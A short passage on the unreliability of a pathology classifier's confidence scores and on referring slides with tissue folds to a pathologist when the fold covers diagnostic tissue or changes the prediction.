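The classifier's confidence does not reliably show which slides need review. Henriksen and colleagues found that ordinarily trained models often gave extreme scores, and that different scans of the same patient could receive extreme scores for opposite outcomes. A check based on the slide itself is safer, but folds are probably too common for a pathologist to review every folded slide.

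The laboratory could refer slides to a pathologist when a fold covers tissue that matters for the diagnosis, or when the prediction changes after the software leaves out the folded patches. The folded area alone is a crude criterion, since a long fold across fat may be harmless while a short one can hide a small tumor. The pathologist can look at the glass slide and, if the fold hides too much, order a new slice from the block.
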